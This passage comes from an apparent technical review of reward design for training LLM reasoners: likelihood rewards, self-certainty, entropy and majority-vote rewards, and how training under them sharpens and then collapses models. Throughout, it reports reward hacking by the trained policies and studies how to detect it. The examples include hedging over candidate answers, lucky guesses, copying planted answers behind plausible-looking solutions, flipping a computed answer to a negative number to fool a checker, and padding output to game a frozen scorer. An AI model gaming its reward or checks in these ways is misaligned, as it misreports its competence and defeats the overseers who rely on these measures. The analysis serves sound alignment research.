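A likelihood reward measures how probable a trace makes the reference answer, so a trace that simply states that answer can score as well as one that derives it. Outcome rewards, which score only the final answer, have the same weakness, and policies do exploit it. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes medical multiple-choice training in which the model gives its answer early and leaves out the detailed reasoning. RLPR subtracts the no-reasoning score, but this doesn't solve the problem because it subtracts the same amount from a guess and a derivation that reach the same answer.

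A policy that doesn't know the answer could also list several candidates and leave the choice open. Whether this pays depends on the formula. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidates, each five tokens long and each beginning with a different token. After listing them, the policy gives each first token a probability of 0.1, and once it sees the first token, it can copy the rest with near certainty. Alternatively, it commits to one candidate at random. If that candidate is wrong, suppose it gives the reference's first token a probability of 0.001 and each later token 0.3. The average rewards are:

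| Trace | Product | Mean | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all ten candidates | 0.10 | 0.82 | −2.3 |
| Commits to one at random | 0.10 | 0.32 | −10.6 |

Listing candidate answers in the trace gains nothing under VeriFree's product, but it more than doubles the reward under RLPR's mean and also raises it strongly under the logarithm. So far this exploit has only been inferred from the formula. Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed a related kind of hedging under the log-probability reward, where policies spread their probability over many plausible answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar exploit of a rule-based checker, on logic puzzles where models are asked for a general rule but only the labels it predicts are checked. Models learned to list the labels instead, one of them on up to 74% of hard puzzles.

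A policy gains most from guessing when there are few possible answers. With four options and an outcome reward, a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time, and the update then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the guess. A likelihood reward removes part of this luck. If the policy assigns equal probability to the four options after every trace, every trace earns 0.25 and none has an advantage. But a trace that settles on option C for no good reason still earns nearly 1 whenever the answer is C.

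Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied lucky guesses on logic questions from the US law school admission test. During training with an outcome reward, accuracy on the training questions rose, but accuracy on the test questions slipped from 45.6% at an intermediate checkpoint to 44.3%, a difference of only three questions out of 230.

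Their remedy provides stronger evidence. They returned to the earlier checkpoint, sampled solutions with correct answers, filtered out those that looked like guesses, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. It reached 53.5%, compared with 48.3% when they chose the solutions at random. To find the guesses, they computed the gradient each solution would produce as a training example, compressed it into a short vector, and sorted the vectors into two clusters. A language model then inspected 16 examples from each cluster to decide which one contained the guesses. For likelihood rewards, this kind of exploit has been argued for but not demonstrated.

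Models can guess short answers even without a list of options. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used a panel of language models to review how eleven models, from GPT-4.1 to Claude Opus 4.8, solved hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the correct answers came from guessing, searching or checking a remembered candidate instead of a proper derivation.

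The panel missed 39% of the cases that human experts had identified, so the true rates may be higher. But the definition is strict. One solution counted as a shortcut because the model found six consecutive primes with a given product by taking the sixth root and testing nearby numbers, which many people would consider sensible. Models seemed to take shortcuts more often when the answer was a whole number than when it was a symbolic formula. This matters for VeriFree because its training answers are at most six tokens long. Ren and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results show that models already take shortcuts but don't show that a likelihood reward strengthens the habit.

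### Teaching the right answer after a wrong trace

The answer term in VeriFree, LaTRO and JEPO can train the policy to ignore its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that ends with 7 apples when the answer is 6. They present this as a hypothesis about LaTRO and JEPO and did not test it.

VeriFree's weighting prevents this only while the policy's answers follow from its traces. Suppose the policy can guess the answer from the question and gives "6" a probability of 0.6 regardless of the trace. The update then also has a weight of 0.6 and makes the answer depend even less on the trace. JEPO's weights always add up to 1 across the group, so the policy is trained on the answer at full weight even if all the traces are bad.

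Tang and colleagues suspected that the policy was memorising when JEPO's answer term had a large weight, which is the closest thing to an observed case of this kind of exploitation. RLPR has no answer term, so it avoids this route to memorising.

### Wrong references and imitation of their style

A policy can't change a fixed reference answer by writing persuasively, but the answer may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded reasoning steps. They also describe an experiment that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

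That experiment used an outcome reward, and a likelihood reward could do worse. If no attempt reproduces the wrong reference, an outcome reward is zero for the whole group and the policy learns nothing from that question. A likelihood reward still ranks the attempts and favours the trace that gives the wrong answer the highest probability. With VeriFree's RLOO the advantages are tiny, but GRPO can scale them up to their usual size unless a filter like RLPR's removes the question. This comparison comes from the formulas, not from an experiment.

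References that are correct but too narrow have been tested directly only in mathematics, where adding equivalent answers to VeriFree's data helped slightly.

A policy can also raise its reward by imitating the style of the references. This probably happens on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' policies predicted long references as well as supervised fine-tuning did, with almost no reasoning, so the improvement can't have come from better traces. For short answers there is only indirect evidence. For example, *DARL* reports that RLPR's policy gave less probability to paraphrases.

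Researchers have measured the effect of style more directly for process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. Gupta and Joshi report that rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained by training against one such model. Researchers could test a likelihood reward the same way, by rephrasing the traces without changing their content and recomputing the reward.

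### A reward that changes with the policy

Because the policy computes its own reward, each update also changes the reward for the same trace. This is mostly harmless with VeriFree's product, since training is meant to raise the probability of a correct reference. With RLPR's mean, the policy could raise its reward without reasoning better, by learning to predict an answer's later tokens from its earlier ones. The group baseline would cancel much of this gain, because the reward would rise for every trace for a question. Scoring with a frozen copy, as VR-CLI does, keeps the reward for a given trace fixed, but the policy can then learn to exploit the frozen copy's quirks.

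VeriFree's record is fairly reassuring. When a policy exploits a judge, the reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls, but in Zhou and colleagues' run with the 8-billion-parameter model, reward and MMLU-Pro accuracy rose together. The most worrying result is the 8-point drop in accuracy that Yu and colleagues saw when they reran VeriFree with one prompt template, though the drop alone could reflect either exploitation or ordinary instability.

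### Plausible traces under outcome rewards

A policy can earn an outcome reward by a shortcut and still write a convincing trace. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted correct answers in mathematics problems, disguised as problem numbers. The policies learned to copy them while writing what looked like solutions. In another experiment, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. One policy worked through a counting problem, reached 115,200 and then gave -115,200 as its answer.

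To detect copied answers, Wang, Joshi and colleagues cut each trace off at several points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much reward it would already earn. The reward tends to come near the end of the trace when the model reasons honestly, but almost at once when it copies the answer. On mathematics, this test had an F1 score of nearly 1.0, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces scored about 0.7. On code, the test scored about 0.6 and the model below 0.1. Trace length did not indicate whether an answer had been copied.

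Wang, Pham and colleagues used the same kind of planted answers to measure the harm. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on clean problems scored 48.4%. Trained instead on problems with planted answers, it scored 67.9% with those hints present, but only 5.7% if an answer also had to stay correct when the hint was wrong.

Both studies tested outcome rewards, not likelihood rewards. Judging from the formulas, planted answers would probably affect likelihood rewards differently. Once the policy can read the answer from the prompt, the reference is highly probable after almost any trace, so the traces earn nearly equal rewards. In RLPR, the no-reasoning score would also be high and would cancel most of the reward. VeriFree's answer term would still train the policy to copy the answer. These effects don't protect against a policy that reaches the answer by an unsound method within the trace and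 then writes a plausible justification, because the reward doesn't check the steps.

### How strong the defence is

Yu and colleagues checked whether RLPR's reward favours long or uncertain responses. For each question, they computed the rank correlation of the reward with response length and with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its next tokens. The correlations averaged −0.060 for length and 0.059 for entropy. Only 8% of questions had a statistically significant correlation, little more than the 5% expected by chance. But with eight responses per question, only a very strong correlation would have been significant, so the near-zero averages are more informative than the 8% figure.

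The responses apparently came from a fixed, publicly released model, not from a policy being trained on this reward. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier also did well on fixed responses before the policy learned to fool it. The result doesn't hold for every likelihood reward either, since Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter traces tended to get higher log-probability rewards. Yu and colleagues do have some evidence from training, where, across three prompt templates, RLPR's response lengths settled at similar levels and its entropy did not collapse.

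VeriFree's good benchmark scores after thousands of updates are further evidence in its favour. But the rival runs also finished with good scores, even though they used Ma and colleagues' verifier, which often accepted a blank space as an answer. Penalties for a missing answer box and for answers of the wrong length may have discouraged the crudest exploits. The comparison therefore shows that VeriFree can match a judge that the policy apparently never exploited, but not how VeriFree would compare if the policy learned to exploit the judge.

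## Self-certainty and other confidence rewards that need no reference answer

Many questions have no reference answer, which rules out a likelihood reward but not a confidence reward. The best-known confidence reward is self-certainty. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as its only reward.

Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and an output $o$ (the reasoning trace and the answer together), it is

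$$\text{self-certainty}(o\mid x)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o_{<t})\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)=-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log(V p_j)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If the policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the step scores $-\tfrac14(\log 2.8+3\log 0.4)$, or about 0.43 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 2.08, and a uniform distribution scores zero.

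The formula counts every token equally, however improbable it is. A policy that is split almost evenly between two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001 and 0.0001, therefore scores 3.57, well above the policy that gave one token a probability of 0.97. Real vocabularies have more than 100,000 tokens, so self-certainty depends mostly on how little probability the policy gives to tokens it would almost never write.

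### One training step

Intuitor is GRPO with self-certainty in place of the verifier's reward. It scores each sampled response by the model's self-certainty and converts the scores into advantages as standard GRPO does.

If four responses score 23.0, 23.5, 24.0 and 25.5, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60, so the update mainly reinforces the fourth response, whether or not its answer is correct. Unlike 0-or-1 rewards, self-certainty scores almost never tie, so Intuitor keeps pushing the policy towards its most confident response even on questions the policy always gets right or always gets wrong.

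### Other measures of confidence

| Reward | Method | What it measures | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Intuitor | Distance of each next-token distribution from uniform | Depends mostly on very improbable tokens; easy text added to a response can raise the average |
| Negative token entropy | RENT, EM-RL | How little the probability is spread out at each step | The average favours repetition; the sum also favours short responses |
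| Sequence probability | RLSC | Probability of writing exactly this response | Strongly favours short responses |
| Top-two gap | RLSF | Lead of the most likely token over the runner-up, averaged over the answer | Low when two wordings are equally good |

These measures can rank the same distributions differently. Entropy is 0.94 for the first four-token distribution, 0.17 for the second and 0.70 for the one split between two tokens, so an entropy reward ranks the split distribution in the middle. The gaps between the top two probabilities are 0.60, 0.96 and almost zero, so a reward based on this gap ranks the split distribution last, while self-certainty ranks it first.

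He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and found biases towards both brevity and repetition. Rewarding sequence probability made responses very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy encouraged the policy to pad its responses with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

In RLSC, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025, *Confidence Is All You Need*) weight each sampled response by its probability plus a small constant, for which they suggest 0.1. A 300-token response whose tokens average a probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about 0.0000002, so the constant makes up almost all of its weight. Nearly every response then gets the same weight, and the update amounts to fine-tuning the policy on its own samples. Ranking responses by confidence therefore probably wasn't what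 improved the model in their experiments.

### Rewarding agreement between answers

Agreement rewards compare several answers to the same question instead of using token probabilities. *TTRL* (2025) trains on test questions without their answers and uses the most frequent final answer as the reference. Responses that match it receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0.

Majority voting works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. Suppose ten responses to a question whose answer is 8/5 give "8/5" three times, "1.6" three times and "2" four times. Six of the ten are correct, but a vote on exact strings picks "2". Mathematical software can recognise that 8/5 and 1.6 are equal, but He et al. point out that many general tasks have no suitable rule for voting.

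EMPO, the method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, tries to relax this requirement by grouping responses by meaning. Each response's reward is the fraction of sampled responses in its group. In the example, "8/5" and "1.6" would both earn 0.6 and "2" would earn 0.4. EMPO still needs a way to decide which responses mean the same thing, which is part of what a judge does.

Majority voting also discards the margin of the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that voting reduces dozens of responses to a single answer, and that on hard problems the most common answer may reflect a systematic error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that no formal account has existed of when such labels can be trusted.

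Even so, training a model on its own voted answers can make its single responses more accurate than the original vote. He et al. applied TTRL to AIME 2024 for 100 passes. Before training, a vote over 1,024 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, while a single response after training was right 68.1% of the time.

One reason may be that many responses still get the correct reward when the vote picks a wrong answer. If three of ten responses share the winning wrong answer and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, those seven correctly earn zero. Training on one problem can also help with another.

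### Intuitor's results

Zhao, Kang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Each update used 128 problems with seven responses each, and the run was about one pass through the data. The comparison runs used GRPO with the correct answers and the same settings. The team later trained larger Qwen models, a Llama 3.2 model and an OLMo 2 model.

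Each cell below gives the score before training, after GRPO with correct answers, and after Intuitor. All the training problems came from MATH.

| Model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (code) | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 / 63.6 / 61.2 | 9.3 / 8.5 / 15.3 | 37.7 / 40.3 / 37.9 | 3.7 / 6.9 / 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 / 75.0 / 75.0 | 2.6 / 20.0 / 19.0 | 49.7 / 51.1 / 51.4 | 4.5 / 8.5 / 12.8 |
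| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 / 75.8 / 77.0 | 22.0 / 29.6 / 30.0 | 56.5 / 57.8 / 58.3 | 8.5 / 17.5 / 20.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 / 49.4 / 47.6 | 10.6 / 12.7 / 13.4 | 34.0 / 36.1 / 35.8 | 11.1 / 13.6 / 12.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 / 37.4 / 37.2 | 2.3 / 2.8 / 2.8 | 29.5 / 29.6 / 29.1 | 6.5 / 7.4 / 7.6 |

On mathematics, Intuitor came within about 2 points of GRPO in every comparison without using reference answers. GRPO with majority voting did equally well, scoring 63.6 on MATH-500 with the 3-billion-parameter model.

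Zhao, Kang and colleagues place more emphasis on the transfer to code, where Intuitor raised the 3-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score from 9.3 to 15.3 and GRPO didn't improve it. They suggest that self-certainty rewards the whole response instead of only its result, and so encourages the policy to explain its reasoning before writing a program.

This advantage depends on model size and on the penalty for drifting from the original model. With the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the two methods score within a point of each other on LiveCodeBench. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with no penalty or a very small one, Intuitor scored 8.1 and 9.0, slightly below the untrained model.

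The results for following instructions are more consistent. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, prefers the model's response to a rival response, with a correction for length. Intuitor improved this score for every model and beat GRPO for all but the Llama model. This is surprising because the training used mathematics problems. Part of the reason is probably that base models respond badly to chat prompts, and almost any training in that format helps.

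### Scoring with a frozen copy

Zhao, Kang and colleagues tested whether it matters that the reward changes along with the policy by computing self-certainty with a frozen copy of the base model instead. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text was easy to predict, so it raised the average self-certainty. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training was stable when the scorer updated along with the policy.

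Zhao, Kang and colleagues conclude that the updating scorer prevents this exploitation, but their larger runs suggest that it doesn't rule padding out, though it may make padding less rewarding. Even before training, the 7-billion-parameter model tended to start an unrelated problem after finishing the one it was given. The prompt for the 3-billion-parameter model had explicitly told it to stop after the answer. With the original settings and the updating scorer, the larger model's habit grew and the policy collapsed at the very start of training. They stabilised training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses per problem.

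### Entropy rewards and RLSC

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two rewards under the name EM-RL. One is the negative sum of the token entropies, and the other is the log-probability of the response. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems and a related 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 coding problems, with four responses per problem.

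| Reward | Five mathematics benchmarks | Two coding benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Correct answers or tests, RLOO | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Correct answers or tests, GRPO | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| Agreement between final answers | 40.7 | |
| Negative token entropy | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Sequence log-probability | 41.6 | 26.4 |

The token-entropy reward beat GRPO on both averages and trailed RLOO by a point or less. However, Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop each run. If that set had answers, as validation sets normally do, the method still partly relied on them. The stopping point matters because confidence rewards tend to harm the model later in training.

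RENT uses the same kind of entropy reward and improved Qwen and Mistral models on mathematics benchmarks and GPQA. In its experiments, accuracy was most closely related to the entropy of the last tokens, especially those of the final answer, and hardly related to the entropy of early tokens. A reward averaged over a long trace may therefore depend mostly on tokens whose entropy has little to do with whether the answer is right.

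Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLSC for only 10 or 20 steps on AIME 2024 problems. Its score rose from 51.4 to 72.6 on MATH-500 and from 10.7 to 32.4 on Minerva. On AIME 2024 itself, the score doubled from 13.3 to 26.7, or from four correct answers out of 30 to eight.

### How much of this is about general reasoning

Intuitor, EM-RL and RLSC trained models on competition mathematics or programming, where a program could have checked the answers. Most of the tests were also mathematical, and results on the few others are less encouraging.

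Intuitor changed the MMLU-Pro scores in the table by −0.4 to +1.8 points. The reward doesn't fully explain these weak results, since GRPO with correct answers gained only 0.1 to 2.6 points. Training on mathematics problems doesn't help much with questions about law or biology. A fairer test would train with self-certainty on a broad set of questions, such as the one Ma and colleagues collected for General-Reasoner.

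EMPO appears to do far better, raising Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1 to 50.1 on MMLU-Pro, but nearly all of this 18-point gain could come from learning to answer in the format that EMPO's test required. Zhao, Kang and colleagues measured the same model without EMPO training at 49.7 when they used the benchmark's own prompt.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a task in which the model reads statements about a person's values and predicts how that person would view a new situation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training and 66.0% to 66.3% after it, depending on the method. They attribute the small gain to the model's confidence reflecting general patterns in its pretraining text rather than the individual's values. Many open-ended tasks probably share this problem. An essay may also have many good openings, and a confidence reward treats the spread of probability across them as uncertainty.

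Outside mathematics, the most thorough test of these rewards is on code. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) trained three models on 6,753 programming problems. It compared four confidence rewards with GRPO, which used the problems' test cases. For two of the models, it also ran a control that gave each response a random reward. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench version 5 problems that each model solved on the first attempt.

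| Model | GRPO with tests | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5 | 14.5 (top-two gap) | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 | 41.5 (self-certainty) | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 17.1 (top-two gap) | 15.5 |

For two of the three models, confidence rewards did about as well as random rewards and clearly worse than rewards based on test cases. In a separate run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with shorter responses, the entropy reward was briefly ahead, peaking at 16.6% at step 30, while GRPO reached 15.4% at step 100.

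Qwen3-4B is an exception, with self-certainty scoring 7 points higher than GRPO. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can use its own confidence as a guide. Size alone can't explain the result, because the 7-billion-parameter model didn't benefit. On version 6 of the benchmark, which contains newer problems, the lead disappears (26.3% against 26.5%). This may be because the model is especially confident about problems resembling those it saw in pretraining, but nobody has tested this. Qwen3-4B also had no random-reward run, so it's unclear how much of its score is due to self-certainty.

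Confidence rewards might still be useful as a warm-up. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with Intuitor for one pass and then with GRPO for another, it reached 67.2 on MATH-500, against 64.4 for two passes of GRPO. Jin and colleagues found no such benefit on code, where GRPO reached 15.1% after 50 steps of self-certainty training and 15.4% without them. The warm-up could still save the work of writing test cases for the early part of training.

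### Answer format, Qwen models and contamination

The early gains are so large and quick that many researchers are suspicious of them. A model is unlikely to learn much mathematics in 10 training steps, but it can easily learn to put its answer in a box and then stop generating text.

Some of the starting scores support this explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.2% of GSM8K, because it produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat prompts. It solved 71.1% after Intuitor and 74.7% after GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, where Zhao, Kang and colleagues didn't use the chat format, the same model improved only from 29.7 to 31.0. Similarly, in one of their code examples, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model returned the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE", and it still did so after 20 steps of training. Li and colleagues also say that the original Qwen model often didn't work properly in their evaluation.

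Rewarding the opposite of confidence can also improve accuracy. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, investigates an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 27.4 points on MATH-500 when training only encouraged higher entropy. RLSC, which is meant to increase confidence, improved the same model by 26.8 points on that benchmark. If raising and lowering confidence help by about the same amount, the direction can't explain the gain. The two do differ later on, since Agarwal and colleagues note that maximising entropy alone eventually ruins the model.

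Research on spurious rewards in 2025 raised the same question about rewards that carry no information. Zhao, Kang and colleagues tested random rewards on Qwen2.5-3B as a control, and these severely damaged the model, so Intuitor's gains there can't come from just any update. But in the code study, random rewards did no worse than most confidence rewards. The learning rate may explain the difference, since Zhao, Kang and colleagues used one at least three times higher than the code study did. Random rewards have no consistent direction, so small updates leave a model roughly where it was, while larger ones can severely damage it.

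A related objection is that these methods work only on Qwen models, whose pretraining may have given them unusually strong mathematical habits. Agarwal and colleagues' results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support this. RLOO with correct answers raised that model's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 19.6 to 25.6, but the two entropy rewards reached only 19.9 and 20.5. Intuitor did better outside the Qwen family, adding 4 points on MATH-500 with Llama 3.2 and 7 with OLMo 2. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, so their gains are less likely to come from format. But Intuitor did not improve the base version of Llama 3.2, which started near zero and stayed there, because the method needs some useful existing habits to strengthen.

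The most serious worry is contamination, the possibility that benchmark questions were in the pretraining data. A model that has memorised an answer will be confident and correct, so a confidence reward would look much better on that benchmark than on new questions. The OLMo 2 result is somewhat reassuring because anyone can check the model's public training data for test questions. Its 7-point gain also nearly matches GRPO's gain with the correct answers.

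*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, addresses contamination more directly. The researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data strictly filtered to remove benchmark material, then minimised entropy on a single unlabelled example for about ten steps. They report substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding, so contamination can't explain all of the improvement. Because one example can't teach a model three subjects, the gains must come from abilities it already had. The paper describes entropy minimisation as reshaping the model's distribution, by making likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less so, rather than as learning in the usual sense.

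## How confidence rewards sharpen a model and then collapse

Most of the gains from confidence rewards come early in training. If training continues, the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, sometimes to zero. He et al. trace both the gains and the fall to *sharpening*, in which training moves probability toward outputs the model already favoured, whether right or wrong.

### The arithmetic of sharpening

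They work this out for TTRL's majority-vote reward. Let $p$ be the total probability that the policy gives to the majority answer. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the current policy. The exact solution multiplies the probability of every response that gives the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

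$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

If $p$ starts at 0.40 and $\beta$ is 1, three full updates raise it to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93. The formula has no term for correctness. If the majority answer is right, accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93%. If it is wrong and the correct answer starts at 0.30, the correct answer's probability falls to 0.18, 0.08 and then 0.03.

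He and colleagues prove that $p$ approaches 1 geometrically if the majority answer never changes and every update makes some progress. The final policy gives only the majority answer, but it keeps the relative probabilities of the different responses that lead to it. Real training takes small steps towards each solution, so in practice the learning rate affects the speed of convergence more than $\beta$ does. Most of their runs had no penalty.

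To check that the majority stays the same, they trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per vote. Each problem's most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the probability, never lost its lead, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. Their normal training uses eight responses per question, which makes the vote much less reliable. If the policy gives a wrong answer probability 0.40, the correct one 0.30, and scatters the rest over many rare answers, the correct answer wins a vote of eight outright about 29% of the time.

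The idea of sharpening appeared earlier in *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* (2024), where Huang, Block and colleagues describe self-improvement as training a model towards responses it already gives a high likelihood. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) points out that both theories treat each problem separately, which limits their ability to explain collapse.

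The theorem doesn't cover self-certainty. He and colleagues sketch an extension to entropy and probability rewards, but they say that self-certainty needs its own analysis, because an improbable response can still pass through a series of very concentrated distributions. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, construct an example in which this matters. A policy starts its answer with one of three tokens, only one of which is correct. Its distribution over the second token is flat after one of the wrong openings, more concentrated after the correct opening, and most concentrated after the other wrong opening. Training on self-certainty changes the probabilities of the openings like this:

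| Stage of training | Wrong opening, low confidence | Correct opening | Wrong opening, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Peak accuracy | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Later | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

Accuracy rises and then falls, while average self-certainty keeps increasing even as accuracy falls. The opening that comes to dominate had a probability of only 1% at the start, so the policy has not sharpened towards the opening that was initially most likely. The example is artificial, but it shows that self-certainty does not always sharpen the initial distribution, contrary to He and colleagues' broad claim that every confidence reward does.

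### Rise and fall on Qwen3-1.7B-Base

He and colleagues train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems in their main experiments. On three sets of competition problems, training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with the correct answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising, but test accuracy and the share of responses given the correct reward both fell.

Changing the settings affected when the policy collapsed but rarely prevented it. When each update used a single response group instead of the full batch of 64, so that later updates relied on outdated samples, the policy collapsed within 20 steps. With 32 responses per question it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the policy's most probable answer more reliably, which evidently speeds up sharpening.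 A penalty for drifting from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the policy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Sharpening each problem separately can't explain this fall. If every question kept its initial majority answer, accuracy would settle at that of the initial vote, which is usually higher than that of a single response. For accuracy to fall far below that level, some questions must have switched from a correct majority answer to a wrong one, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

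Another of their experiments suggests that the damage spreads to questions outside the training set. They collected one round of votes on 1,024 questions, froze the resulting rewards and made 1,024 small updates. The voting reward reached 1, as the theory predicts, but accuracy on all three test sets dropped to zero. The set-up was deliberately extreme, with later updates using very outdated samples. Even so, the theory predicts only that the policy will settle on its most likely answers to the training questions, not that it will lose the ability to answer others.

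### Gradual decline, very short outputs and repetition

How the model collapses depends on the reward. With self-certainty or majority voting, He and colleagues saw a gradual decline and no full collapse within one pass through the data. Sequence probability failed sooner because of the bias towards short outputs described earlier. Average log-probability and average entropy also failed sooner, because of repetition. If a response has 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, appending 200 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.255 without adding any reasoning.

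He and colleagues suggest that averaging over length would fix the bias towards short outputs. But in their own experiments, the policy rewarded with average log-probability, which applies this correction, collapsed into repetition.

*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) separates the effects of length and confidence. One reward penalises length and ignores confidence. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 63.1, slightly above the 62.6 from training with correct answers. Summed entropy, which penalises both length and uncertainty, reached 60.7, and average entropy, which penalises only uncertainty, reached 55.7. A fourth reward favoured confident tokens but also increased with every extra token, and both Qwen3 models got worse from the start.

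So much of the apparent benefit of confidence rewards may come from shorter responses. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 67.9 on MATH-500, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 70.2. One likely reason is that the 8B model's long responses often hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

### Gains from wrong answers

Answer format explains some of the early gains too. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, three confidence rewards improved most base models for about 20 steps, after which accuracy declined, in some cases to below the starting point. For Qwen2.5-3B, they separated correct answers from correctly formatted ones on the 500 problems of MATH-500:

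| Training steps | Correct answer, correct format | Correct answer, wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A benchmark that requires the right format would show a gain of 28 problems by step 20, although the model was solving two fewer. By step 40 it was solving 30 fewer than at the start. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers. The two columns appear to have been swapped.)

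Zhang and colleagues also counted words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a further step in the reasoning. With self-certainty training, their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. The policy tends to be uncertain at these words, so rewarding confidence discourages them. This plausibly explains why accuracy rises and then falls, because losing these words at first cuts needless deliberation and helps the policy finish its answer, but later removes checks that it needed. The evidence is only a correlation, since no experiment kept the words in place to test whether accuracy would still fall.

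He et al. trained a policy on 25 MATH-500 problems, each in a separate run with 100 passes. They rewarded average log-probability and tracked the policy's greedy answer. That answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the policy became more confident in its initial answer. When a wrong answer became right, the response with the highest reward had usually been correct already.

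Training on errors can still help with other problems. He et al. trained on six problems, again one at a time, whose highest-reward responses were mostly wrong, and two held-out problems went from wrong to right. Both had also improved when the policy trained on them directly, so they were probably easy to correct. The experiment shows that such transfer can happen but doesn't establish that it is common.

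A larger test used 32 problems for which the base model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers used for training was correct, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. The policy can't have learned correct answers from these votes. It may have learned the format, or learned to commit to its preferred answer, which helps on any problem where that answer is right.

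### The number of training problems

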